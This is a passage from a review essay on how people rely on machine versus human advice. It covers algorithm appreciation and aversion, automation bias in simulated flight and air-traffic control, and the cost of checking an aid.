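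Prahl predicted that these expectations would influence people more when they had just worked with the other kind of advisor, which psychologists call a contrast effect. After people have made several forecasts with a human advisor, a machine's supposed consistency should stand out more, and so should any inconsistency.

To test this, Prahl asked 308 participants to make 20 forecasts about hospital operations, such as what share of next month's surgical gloves should be in smaller sizes. The advice came from either a software program or an experienced surgeon. After ten forecasts, participants rated their advisor and received a new one, of either the same or the other kind. The new advisor's advice was better than the participant's initial forecast every time except on the sixth and eighth forecasts, when it was worse.

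Over the first three forecasts after the switch, participants gave an average weight of 0.54 to a machine that had replaced a person and 0.44 to a person who had replaced a machine. Most of this difference came from the second forecast, where the gap was 0.19. The gap on the first forecast was 0.10 and not statistically significant, and it had disappeared by the third, so any preference for the machine was brief.

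The next table shows how far the weight of advice dropped from its average over the previous six forecasts to the forecast immediately after the first bad advice.

| New advisor | Advisor it replaced | Change in weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Person | −0.27 |
| Machine | Machine | −0.11 |
| Person | Person | −0.20 |
| Person | Machine | −0.08 |

As Prahl predicted, a machine lost more influence if it had replaced a person, and a person lost less after replacing a machine. When the new advisor was the same kind as the old one, the person lost more than the machine. Averaged over what each advisor had replaced, machines lost about 0.19 and people about 0.14, but participants varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance. The apparent double standard therefore depends on the order in which participants met the two kinds of advisor, and the results don't show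 that people are generally harsher on machines.

Expectancy violations theory does not fit all of Prahl's results either. Earlier research on the theory suggested that people may excuse a first negative violation and hold a second one against the offender. In Prahl's experiment, the extra penalty for a machine that had replaced a person appeared after the first piece of bad advice, with no significant effect after the second. Prahl points out that the design was poorly suited to studying what happened next, because the two pieces of bad advice came close together and few forecasts followed.

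The group that received two machines in a row reported more negative emotions with the second. This is also hard to explain, because if the first machine's mistakes had already lowered their expectations, the second machine's mistakes should have bothered them less.

A more basic problem is that Prahl did not ask participants, before the advice began, what they expected. As Prahl notes, researchers often infer expectations from how people react when they are violated. If a sharp drop in reliance is the only evidence that expectations were high, high expectations can't explain the drop. In Prahl's next experiment, replacing one kind of advisor with the other had no effect on how much people used the advice, so the contrast effect itself needs more support.

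### Rating the person higher without relying on them more

People do not necessarily rely more on the advisor they rate more highly, as they would if expectations led to trust and trust led to reliance. In the replacement experiment, participants who moved from a person to a machine rated the machine's advice as lower in quality than the person's. But neither these ratings nor participants' emotions when receiving advice predicted how much they used it in any group. *Out with the humans, in with the machines?* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2021) also found that people rated human advisors as more expert and more useful. An earlier forecasting experiment, *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017), found no general tendency to use human advice more than automated advice.

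Part of the mismatch may come from timing. Prahl's participants rated each advisor once, after ten forecasts that included bad advice, so the ratings may be a poor guide to what they thought during the first few. Politeness may also raise the ratings of human advisors. Participants felt they owed the human advisor something in return for the help, and people may find it unpleasant to say they distrust another person. Participants could be grateful for the advice without moving their forecasts closer to it.

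Trust may also affect reliance less when the partner is human. *The dynamics of trust* compares trust in automation with trust in human partners in two simulated process control experiments. In the first, people gave more of the work to a partner they trusted more, but the relationship was weaker when the partner was human. If this holds for advice too, extra trust would increase reliance on a human advisor less than on a machine, and the same loss of trust after an error would reduce reliance on the machine more. Researchers who see reliance on a machine fall faster therefore can't assume that trust in it fell faster.

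### When is a high expectation a bias?

People who expect a statistical model to forecast better than a person are often right. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10 per cent on average. Someone who gives a model's advice more weight for this reason is not making a mistake.

How much extra weight a belief justifies depends on how accurate people think each source is. If the judge's and advisor's errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the best weight on the advice is

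best weight = (judge's typical error)² ÷ [(judge's typical error)² + (advisor's typical error)²]

Suppose a participant expects an error of about 10 from herself, 10 from a human advisor and 8 from a machine. She should put a weight of 0.50 on the person's advice and 0.61 on the machine's. That gap is about as large as the biggest preference for the algorithm on easy pictures in the crowd-counting experiments. Participants who thought the crowd was about as accurate as they were could have justified that preference just by believing that the algorithm's errors would be a fifth smaller than the crowd's.

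To tell a reasonable expectation from a bias, researchers would need to ask participants, before giving them any advice, how accurate they expect each source to be. They could then check whether those expectations match the real accuracy of such sources, and whether participants give each source's advice as much weight as their expectations justify. The soldier experiments don't allow the first check because the researchers decided how accurate the contrast detector would be, so there was no real detector's record to compare with the students' expectations.

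A more direct test would give participants long, believable records showing that a person and a machine had been equally accurate on the same kind of question. People who had favoured the machine only because they expected it to be more accurate should then treat the two alike. Any remaining preference would be a bias, or at least would need a different explanation. Van Dongen and van Maanen's number-sequence task came close to this design but had no human advisor.

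Reactions to errors need a standard of their own. Suppose someone expects an advisor to be right a proportion p of the time, and is as sure of this as if they had already seen n cases. After one error, the estimate should fall to

new estimate = n × p ÷ (n + 1)

With n = 10, an estimate of 93 per cent for a machine falls to about 85, and one of 77 per cent for a person falls to 70. The machine's estimate falls slightly more, as the schema predicts, but remains higher. If people rank the machine below the person after both have made the same mistakes, they have marked the machine down by more than this rule implies.

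They may still have a good reason, because the rule assumes that each error is isolated. Some machines fail all at once, for instance when a sensor breaks, and one error is then a sign that many more will follow. An experiment could separate sensible caution from prejudice by having both kinds of advisor make isolated errors in one condition and start failing without recovering in another. People who were merely cautious would learn to forgive the isolated errors, whichever advisor made them.

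## Why people stop checking an aid

The students in Skitka's study thought their monitoring aid was less reliable than it was, yet they relied on it and made errors that a glance at a gauge would have prevented. A belief that machines rarely err can't easily explain this. According to a rival account, people over-rely on aids because checking takes effort and attention, whatever they think of machines in general.

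Mosier and Skitka proposed three explanations. People may save effort by using the aid's output as a mental shortcut, since they tend to avoid thinking harder than a task seems to require. They may treat the computer as an authority with better judgement than their own, which is close to the explanation based on expectations. Or they may feel that they share responsibility with the aid and so do less themselves, as people often do in groups. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as alone.

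These explanations predict different lapses. Someone who is saving effort, or leaving the job to the aid, will not look at the gauges. Someone who defers to the aid's authority may look at the gauges, see that they contradict the aid, and follow it anyway.

### Omission and commission errors in simulated flight

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to report the flight experiment with 80 students. Students with the aid missed far more of the events it did not announce than students without one, and they followed about two thirds of its six wrong directives. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

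Students without the aid did better only on the events that the aid missed. On the 88 events where it worked properly, students with the aid averaged 83 correct responses and the others averaged 72, so the aided group did better over the whole session. But according to the published abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated that result as a warning about modern cockpit design.

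The students with the aid followed the moving target with the joystick no more accurately than the other group. They also found the experiment just as difficult and reported trying just as hard. If the aid freed some of their attention, it isn't clear how they used it. This counts somewhat against the idea that people stop watching the gauges in order to attend to something else, although the students may have relaxed without noticing.

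A questionnaire afterwards gave some support to all three explanations. Students who agreed that they could off-load responsibility onto the aid made more errors of both kinds, as did students who thought it helped them respond accurately. The correlations were .44 for omission errors and around .6 for commission errors. Students who estimated that the aid often gave wrong directives made fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −.44. Skitka interprets this last result the other way round, as if the students with the most faith in the aid had made the fewest errors. The figures suggest instead that a low opinion of the aid gave students some protection. Alternatively, students who checked the gauges more often may have both avoided errors and noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

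### Colleagues, training and accountability

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether a partner, a reminder or training would make people check the aid's directives. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the directives, and others learned that they had to. Another group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

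Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 per cent. If two people each miss 31 per cent of events independently, both will miss the same event about 10 per cent of the time, so pairs should have missed about 0.6 of the six. But pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. We would expect this if each partner left the watching to the other or to the aid, but the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and may have missed events because of them.

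Only the training made a difference, and it affected only commission errors. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.31 for those taught that they must verify and 3.84 for those taught that they could verify. The gap between the first two groups is small relative to the standard deviations, which were about 2, so the evidence that teaching people about the errors works better than simply ordering them to verify is weak.

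It makes sense that training would help more with commission errors, because a wrong directive gives people an occasion to check. To avoid an omission error, they have to remember to check without a prompt. But a prompt alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the word "Verify" didn't help. Perhaps people learned to ignore it because it appeared with every directive, and nearly all the directives were right.

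People might also check more if they had to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias* with professional pilots in a simulated modern cockpit. Making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply tend both to feel accountable and to check.

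Accountability worked better with students. In an experiment Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots may already feel as accountable as an experimenter could make them.

### When the contrary evidence costs nothing to find

A student who follows a wrong directive may have overlooked the gauge or may have seen it and dismissed it. To separate these possibilities, Skitka gave 70 students the gauge readings and asked them to imagine flying an aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The flight computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing.

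*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight simulation in which 75 per cent of pilots using an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine on its mistaken advice, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

Skitka's students each made 18 choices between following the computer and following the gauges. The stated reliability of each source was 50, 80 or 90 per cent, and the nearest airport was either close or far. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Two more versions, one about a car with engine trouble and one about a nuclear reactor, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. In the aircraft version, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

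Skitka concludes that people made commission errors in the flight task because they failed to check the gauges. This is the best evidence for the effort account, but it has two limits. The researchers stated exactly how reliable each source was, which left little room for beliefs about machines to have an effect. Some students also had a preference even though the average was near zero. In the aircraft version, the most common scores were −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

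The car and reactor versions suggest another reason for commission errors. In both, one source indicated a problem that called for action while the other indicated that all was well, and students tended to follow the source that called for action. In the reactor version, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges implied one. The tendency disappeared in the car version when stopping meant getting stuck in a dangerous part of town. In the flight simulations, the aid always recommended doing something and the gauges usually implied doing nothing, so some of the students who pressed a button in response to a wrong directive may have acted as a precaution.

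### How attention drifts away from a reliable aid

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both kinds of error by what people attend to. Their model runs roughly as follows:

1. A person comes to the task with some readiness to leave the monitoring to the aid. This depends on their attitudes to technology and on how reliable and consistent the aid has been.
2. Workload, competing tasks, tiredness and motivation influence whether this readiness changes what the person attends to.
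3. If it does, the person looks at the underlying information less often, or looks without taking it in.
4. While the aid is right, nothing bad happens, and the person becomes readier still to leave the monitoring to it.
5. When the aid fails, the person lacks the information needed to notice, and makes an omission or commission error. If they do notice, they trust the aid less and monitor it more closely.

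Experience can lead people to check less, because most checks on a good aid find nothing wrong. Someone who uses an aid once a day, and gets a wrong answer once in 1,000 uses, will wait nearly three years on average for the first error. If they have stopped checking by then, they may not notice the error and so learn nothing from it. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that in the study of professional pilots, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

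Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's crew experiment suggests that training can at least reduce it. Students who learned about the errors made a third fewer commission errors than those given ordinary instructions, but they still followed the aid on more than two of the six occasions when it was wrong, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

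In the model, trust in machines still helps to determine how ready people are to stop monitoring, and Parasuraman and Manzey describe both complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust". But over-reliance can also grow in people who had no initial faith in machines. A sceptic who checks everything for a month and finds nothing wrong has good reason to check less in the second month.

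### Inside a single decision

Attention to a gauge is hard to observe, but response times give some indication of how people use advice. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues analysed both answers and response times in a simulated air-traffic control task. Two aircraft at the same altitude flew towards the point where their paths crossed. Participants had eight seconds to decide whether the aircraft would come within five nautical miles of each other, which counts as a conflict.

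Each of the 24 participants made 2,400 decisions over two sessions, 1,200 alone and 1,200 with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. The aid's advice appeared beside each aircraft while participants watched the display, so they could compare it with what they saw. The next table compares trials with the aid to similar trials without it.

| Aid's advice | Accuracy with the aid | Accuracy alone | Time for a correct answer with the aid | Time alone |
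|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94 per cent | 89 per cent | 2.08 seconds | 2.03 seconds |
| Wrong | 73 per cent | 89 per cent | 2.48 seconds | 2.02 seconds |

Correct advice made participants more accurate but no faster. Wrong advice made them less accurate, and when they still got the answer right, they took nearly half a second longer.

Strickland and colleagues use a model in which evidence for each answer builds up separately, and the person gives whichever answer first reaches a threshold. Advice could speed up the build-up towards the recommended answer (excitation) or slow down the build-up towards the other one (inhibition). With enough excitation, a person could answer from the advice alone, but with only inhibition, they would still need evidence from the display to reach the threshold.

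A made-up example shows why the response times suggest inhibition. Suppose two aircraft are in conflict, and a person answers once the evidence for either answer reaches 10 points. Evidence builds at 5 points a second for "conflict" and 3 for "no conflict", so "conflict" reaches the threshold after two seconds on average, though random variation sometimes puts "no conflict" first. If correct advice slows "no conflict" to 2 points a second, such mistakes become rarer, but the right answer still takes two seconds. If wrong advice slows "conflict" to 4 points a second, the right answer takes 2.5 seconds and mistakes become more common.

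The researchers fitted the model to the data and found both effects, but inhibition was much larger. The thresholds hardly changed. People with the aid therefore seem to have kept looking at the aircraft and used the advice mainly to hold back the answer that contradicted it.

Participants may have kept looking because accepting wrong advice carried a heavy penalty. They earned one point towards a cash bonus for a right answer and lost one for most errors, but lost nine for accepting wrong advice. They didn't know the exact figures, only that they would lose substantially more by accepting wrong advice than by rejecting good advice.

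The bonus also complicates any judgement of how well participants used the aid. With the aid, they were right about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent alone and the 90 per cent they would have achieved by always following its advice. But in 100 such trials, they would reject good advice about 5.4 times and accept bad advice about 2.7 times, for a score of around 62 points. If they had ignored the aid and performed as they did alone, they would have scored around 69. Relying on the aid was therefore misuse when judged by the bonus, even though it improved accuracy, but participants could hardly have worked this out from what they knew.

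A follow-up experiment by Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, compared aids that were right 75 and 95 per cent of the time in the same kind of task. People used the less reliable aid mainly as an advisor. With the more reliable one, the advice itself counted as evidence for the recommended answer, so it could move them towards that answer regardless of what the display showed. Participants who trusted an aid more also tended to use its advice more directly as evidence.

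This result supports both accounts to some extent. People relied less on the display when the aid was better, as they would if they checked only when checking seemed worth the effort. But the link with trust suggests that their opinion of the aid helped them decide whether it was worth checking. Relying less on the display was not necessarily a mistake, since better advice deserves more influence.

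### What a check costs

People over-rely on automated aids even when they have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks, including cancer detection in medical images, computerised interpretation of heart traces and clinical decision support. Early research had mostly studied people doing several tasks at once, which made divided attention a natural explanation.

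Checking can be laborious even without a competing task. A doctor who receives no warning about a prescription can confirm that it is safe only by looking up the drug, the dose and the patient's other medicines. Lyell and Coiera call this difficulty "verification complexity".

A simple formula shows when a check is worth making:

expected gain from checking = (1 − r) × k × L − c

If checking never leads people to reject good advice, the average gain from a check is (1 − r)kL − c, where r is the aid's reliability, k is the chance that a check will expose a wrong recommendation, L is the loss from following one, and c is the loss from making the check, including any attention it takes from other tasks. Suppose following a wrong recommendation loses 10 points, a check takes away half a point, and checks always expose errors. With an aid that is right 94 per cent of the time, each check gains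 0.1 points on average. At 97 per cent, each check loses 0.2 points on average, and a sensible person will stop checking.

In the effort account, k is high and c is low when a task is demonstrable, because the evidence is at hand and everyone can recognise a correct answer. For an algebra problem, substituting the proposed answer into the equation takes seconds and shows whether it is right. For the soldier in the vanished photograph, k is zero, so more effort would not help. Over-reliance in Mosier and Skitka's sense should be most common between these extremes, where people could check but would find it tedious.

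Over-reliance should become less common when checking takes less effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations of the system's answer reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. Paying people more for being right also reduced it. We would expect these results if people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and they are harder to explain by a fixed belief about machines.

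Explanations can help people use automated advice more accurately, though they do not always make people check it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two plans for sending uninhabited vehicles on missions. A system that was right 75 per cent of the time recommended one of the plans. When the display also showed which environmental conditions the system had considered and how it expected them to affect each plan, students used its advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work less demanding. The extra information seems to have made the advice easier to check.

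But in two of the earlier studies that Tatasciore and colleagues review, explanations mainly helped people accept right advice and did less to help them reject wrong advice. In another, people given more explanation rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. In a fourth, explanations helped people catch the system's errors when they had been told to expect low reliability but not when they had been told to expect high reliability, perhaps because they then didn't read the explanations closely. The formula predicts this too, because checking a very reliable system is seldom worth even a small effort.

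Tatasciore and colleagues also told some students whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. These ratings made no overall difference to how well the students used the advice. When the rating was lower, they rejected more of the system's advice, both right and wrong. A confidence rating can show people when checking is most likely to be worthwhile, but it doesn't make checking easier.

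Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar measures in a 2021 experiment with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI system. Some participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but participants liked the more effective designs less.

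In van Maanen's number-sequence task, by contrast, students who predicted first agreed with the aid as often as students who saw its answer first. The results may differ because someone choosing an ingredient can think again about what is in it, whereas van Maanen's students had only a suspected pattern, with random changes mixed in, so their own answers did little to help them judge whether the aid was wrong. The two experiments also differed in their tasks, advice and measures of reliance, so other explanations are possible.

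### Evidence nobody consulted and evidence people overrode

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. Both require contrary evidence that the person could reasonably have consulted, so neither applies to a student who has only a faint memory of a photograph or an operator whose workload leaves no time to check. Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak bias with negligence and regard strong bias as more troubling, because the person has handed over a judgement that they were in a position to make.

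Mosier and Skitka's three explanations fit this distinction fairly well. Effort-saving and shared responsibility lead to weak bias, and deference to authority leads to strong bias. Skitka's scenarios showed little sign of strong bias on average, at least among students who knew exactly how reliable each source was.

Beliefs about computers seem to matter more when the evidence is easy to get. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in one of Skitka's earlier studies, where all the information was readily available, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow recommendations that contradicted that information. In the 2000 accountability experiment, where participants had to stay vigilant to gather the information, the same belief was only weakly related to commission errors. This makes sense if people decide whether to look at the information based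 on the effort involved, and rely on their beliefs about computers to choose between sources after they have looked.

The professional pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested sometimes "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who checks the instruments but wrongly recalls that they agreed with the computer has neither neglected the evidence nor knowingly overridden it. The attention model can account for this, since people can look at information without taking it in. Because of such false memories, researchers cannot tell weak from strong bias just by asking people afterwards what they saw.

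The effort account is the only one that explains why students who underrated their aid still missed so many of the events it failed to announce. It also explains why Skitka found no general preference for the computer once the gauge readings took no effort to get. But it doesn't explain why people would favour a machine over a person, because copying a colleague's answer saves just as much effort. None of Skitka's flight experiments included a person giving the same prompts as the aid, so they can't show whether the students would have stopped checking a human assistant just as readily.

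## Does the preference depend on demonstrability?

Prahl's claim that people favour automated advice only on demonstrable tasks comes from the introduction to an experiment that tested it directly. Prahl reported the experiment in the 2018 dissertation and, with Van Swol, in a 2021 article. All the participants saw the same graphs and received advice of the same quality, but some believed they were making decisions about hospital supplies and others about humanitarian relief. Prahl predicted that people would use a machine's advice less than a person's in the relief task. They didn't, and the small difference between the tasks was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

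### The same graphs in two settings

Each graph showed how the shares of two items had changed over several years. In the hospital version, participants made forecasts about gloves and other supplies, as in Prahl's replacement experiment. In the relief version, a graph might show starvation deaths in Uganda's two largest refugee camps, and participants would decide how to split the next food shipment between them. Prahl regarded the hospital task as high in demonstrability and the relief task as low, because decisions about lives call for value judgments.

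The advice came from a software program or a doctor with ten years' experience in the relevant organisation. After every forecast, participants saw the size of their error and its estimated consequences. The estimate for each percentage point of error was either a $1,000 cost to the hospital or 100 deaths.

Prahl analysed 308 people in the hospital task and 367 in the relief task. Over the first ten forecasts, hospital participants gave an average weight of .500 to the machine's advice and .543 to the person's, a difference just short of significance (p = .051). In the relief task, the weights differed by only about .01, which was not significant. The gap between advisors did not differ significantly between the tasks (p = .077).

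Given that p-value, the setting may or may not have affected the preference, but the figures limit how far the results could support the claim. The machine did about .05 worse relative to the person in the hospital task than in the relief task. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from .11 worse to .01 better. In the crowd-counting experiments, people gave the algorithm up to .11 more weight than the crowd. If the "demonstrable" setting had increased the preference for the machine by anything close to that much, this experiment would very probably have detected it.

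There is also little evidence that people preferred the human in the hospital task. A second set of averages in the dissertation gives nearly equal weights, .516 for the machine and .523 for the person, apparently because it includes people who met each advisor in the second half. During the second ten forecasts, neither the task nor the type of advisor made a significant difference. The hospital group also seems to be the same 308 people as in the replacement experiment, since the group sizes match, so it is not a new test of how people use advice on hospital forecasts.

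### Why the test was weak

Both tasks were forecasts. Neither had a demonstrable answer in Laughlin and Ellis's sense when participants responded, because nobody could deduce next month's figures from the graph.

Participants did not see much difference in this respect either. On a seven-point scale, they rated their agreement that the task had "no right answers" at 2.64 for relief and 2.35 for the hospital. The difference was statistically significant but was only a quarter of a standard deviation, and both averages were on the "disagree" side of the scale. Dividing food between two camps is partly a question of values, but participants saw a percentage error after every answer, which probably led them to conclude, reasonably, that one split was correct.

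The two tasks differed far more in what was at stake. Participants rated how much their decisions were about human life at 5.57 in the relief task and 2.94 in the hospital task. On average, they also gave more weight to advice from both kinds of advisor in the relief task. If the preference for one advisor had changed sharply between the tasks, the cause could have been the lives at stake rather than demonstrability.

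Participants also rated the person as more expert and more useful than the machine by about the same margin in both tasks. Their reliability ratings did not depend on the task and advisor in the way Prahl had predicted. If people favour machines because they expect better performance, we wouldn't expect these participants to favour the machine in either task. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that making a task sound demonstrable is enough to produce the preference, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if demonstrability really changed.

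Some of the results don't fit the expectation account either. Prahl predicted that people's opinion of an advisor's expertise would affect their use of its advice more in the hospital task than in the relief task. Instead, opinion and use were related only in the relief task in the first half, and about equally strongly in both tasks in the second half.

### From body weight to romantic attraction

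Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tried a much wider range of tasks. The first was to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, which has a definite answer. The second was to forecast where songwould place on the Billboard chart. The third, the most subjective they could think of, was to read a description of a stranger, Julia or Mike, and predict how attractive, funny and enjoyable that person would find a potential date.

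Everyone in each experiment received the same numbers as advice, labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people. Both labels were true, because the researchers had averaged earlier participants' answers, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

| Task | Participants | Weight on the algorithm's advice | Weight on other people's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 202 | .45 | .30 |
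| Places in the song chart | 215 | .37 | .21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | .38 | .26 |

People favoured the algorithm in all three tasks. The gap was slightly smaller for romantic attraction than for body weight, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the difference is real. Rough confidence intervals run from .05 to .25 for body weight and from .06 to .18 for attraction.

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict how people had responded in the attraction experiment, the researchers wrongly expected participants to give human advice .14 more weight than the algorithm's.

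However, these tasks are less subjective than they sound. The song chart is a published record of what other people listen to. In the attraction task, participants predict what Julia would think, which is also a question of fact about somebody else, although the experimenters had no answer key. Participants don't report their own tastes in either task. Logg and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people did choose for themselves, and relied on friends over automated recommendations for books, films and jokes. *Algorithm Appreciation* reports a suggestion from Noah Castelo and colleagues that people may welcome algorithms more when deciding for others than for themselves. But people may have relied on friends simply because they thought their friends knew more about their tastes.

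Logg's experiments also compared automated advice with a weak human advisor, an ordinary participant or a group of them, whereas Prahl's human advisor was a doctor with a decade of relevant experience. As with the "novice" and "expert" luggage screeners, the choice of human advisor may explain more of the difference in results than the choice of task.

### Choosing an algorithm, and experts who ignored it

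In two more of Logg's experiments, people chose between an algorithm and a person. In one, 39 of 52 people chose to see the algorithm's advice about the man's weight rather than another participant's. In the other, which used materials from Dietvorst's airline study, 403 people chose whose ranking of a state would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, and when it was themselves, 66 per cent did.

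In the airline experiment, people choosing between the algorithm and another participant had more confidence in the algorithm (3.80 on average) than in the other person (2.53). They had not seen either perform, but they had a reason to expect more from the algorithm, because it was described as "sophisticated" and its makers as "thoughtful analysts", while the other person was just another participant.

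In a further experiment, 671 participants preferred the algorithm's advice but still underused it. The human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's was based on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of .24 and the algorithm's .34. By Logg and colleagues' standard, they should have moved their estimates halfway towards the single person's and all the way to the average of the 314, so they underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

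Their last main experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals. Both groups estimated the man's weight and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The forecasts had no answer yet, but across the four questions members of the public gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source, and the effect of the label differed significantly between the groups (p = .025).

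The professionals and the public forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as human, but the public did better when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, because the professionals had largely ignored it. The groups also differed in other ways, and 67 of the 70 professionals were men. Even so, one group showed a clear preference and the other hardly any on the same questions, so the preference can't depend only on the task.

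### Tasks that seem objective

People may care less about whether a task has a demonstrable answer than about whether it seems objective. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trusted and relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. A task is objective here if it involves things people can measure, and subjective if it depends on opinion or intuition.

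This distinction sorts tasks differently from demonstrability. Buying shares seems objective because it involves prices and returns, but it is a judgmental task in Laughlin's scheme because nobody can demonstrate today which share will do best.

Castelo and colleagues also found that making a task seem more objective led people to trust and use algorithms more. This is better evidence than a comparison of different tasks, because the task stays the same.

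The perceived objectivity of a task seems to matter at least partly because people use it to judge what a machine is likely to be good at. In *Let the Machine Decide*, a short account of the research, Castelo and colleagues explain that people think humans and machines share logic, but that machines lack emotion and intuition. People therefore expect algorithms to do worse at tasks they approach intuitively. Making an algorithm's emotional abilities seem more humanlike increased people's use of it for subjective tasks, even though the tasks remained just as subjective.

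People make similar inferences when they choose an adviser. In *Good advice is beyond all price* (2019), Nicholas Hertz and Eva Wiese offered participants advice from a human, a robot or a computer on either an analytical or a social task. Participants who chose an adviser before learning which task they would do tended to choose the human. Those who knew the task first tended to choose a machine for analytical work and a human for social work.

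A social task can have a right answer, though. If an actor posed as frightened for a photograph, "fear" is the correct label. Someone who asks a human rather than an algorithm to label the photograph is judging which of them reads faces better, and they can't work that out just from knowing that a right answer exists.

The survey in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* covered 100 tasks drawn from everyday life, academic papers and popular portrayals of AI. It measured four factors that might affect whether people want to delegate a task: their motivation to do it themselves, its difficulty, its risk and their trust in the AI. Trust was most closely related to how much people wanted to delegate. People seldom wanted to hand over a task entirely and strongly preferred arrangements in which a person took the lead. These were stated preferences about AI control, so they don't show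 whose advice people would follow.

### Sweets in a box

In *Whose Advice Counts More*, Mesbah, Tauchert and Buxmann tested the idea of a match between adviser and task by measuring how people used advice. They played 198 participants recordings of someone shaking a box of Tic Tacs and asked how many sweets it contained. The boxes held 7, 11, 16 or 29, so there was always a right answer, but participants couldn't open the box and learned how they had done only at the end.

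The researchers gave both advisers a believable qualification. Both had received special training in the task, and the human also had perfect pitch. Participants gave the AI's advice an average weight of .34 and the human's .26. They also rated the AI as more expert, giving it 4.72 on a seven-point scale and the human 3.99.

The researchers set the advice by its distance from each participant's own guess, so this preference had nothing to do with accuracy. The AI had a clear advantage when its advice was within three sweets of the guess (.28 against .17), but not when it was at least seven away (.40 against .36). Mesbah and colleagues suggest that people feel they must respond to a very different estimate, whoever gives it.

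A separate group of 149 people read about the game without playing it, and each rated how well one of the advisers suited the task. The AI was rated slightly higher, but the reported p-value of .042 is one-tailed, and a two-tailed test would give about .08. Of five qualities the researchers measured, including honesty and concern for the user, only expertise was significantly related to how suitable the adviser seemed.

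Mesbah and colleagues conclude that perceived fit can predict whose advice people will use. But they tested only one task, so they can show only that both measures favoured the AI. To establish that fit predicts the preference, they would need to show that people favour the human on tasks where the human seems to fit better. Still, their results, like Castelo's, suggest that perceived ability plays a central role.

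### When people can check the advice

Unlike these tasks, the remote associates test lets people confirm the advice for themselves. They see three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them. Finding "cheese" may be difficult, but anyone who receives it as advice can try it with each word in a few seconds.

Bogert, Nina Lauharatanahirun and Schecter used this test in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* (2022). Their 154 participants answered each puzzle, received advice of varying quality from an algorithm or a crowd, and answered again. Participants who received algorithmic advice changed their answers 13 per cent more often and were more confident in their final answers, but they were 13 per cent less likely to find the correct solution.

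This is the clearest case of people favouring a machine on a task where they could easily check its advice. It supports the literal version of Prahl's claim, because the preference appeared on a demonstrable task. But if people favour machines because they can't verify the answer, the preference should have been weak here. Perhaps participants didn't bother to check, or a wrong suggestion from an algorithm persuaded them that a poor association was good enough. The experiment didn't include a version where checking was impossible, so we can't tell whether the preference would have been stronger there.

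Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, offers a mathematical account of how checking and beliefs about ability should interact. An evaluator sees some evidence about the quality of an answer and also knows whether it came from a human or an algorithm. The evaluator's bias against the algorithm is

bias = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

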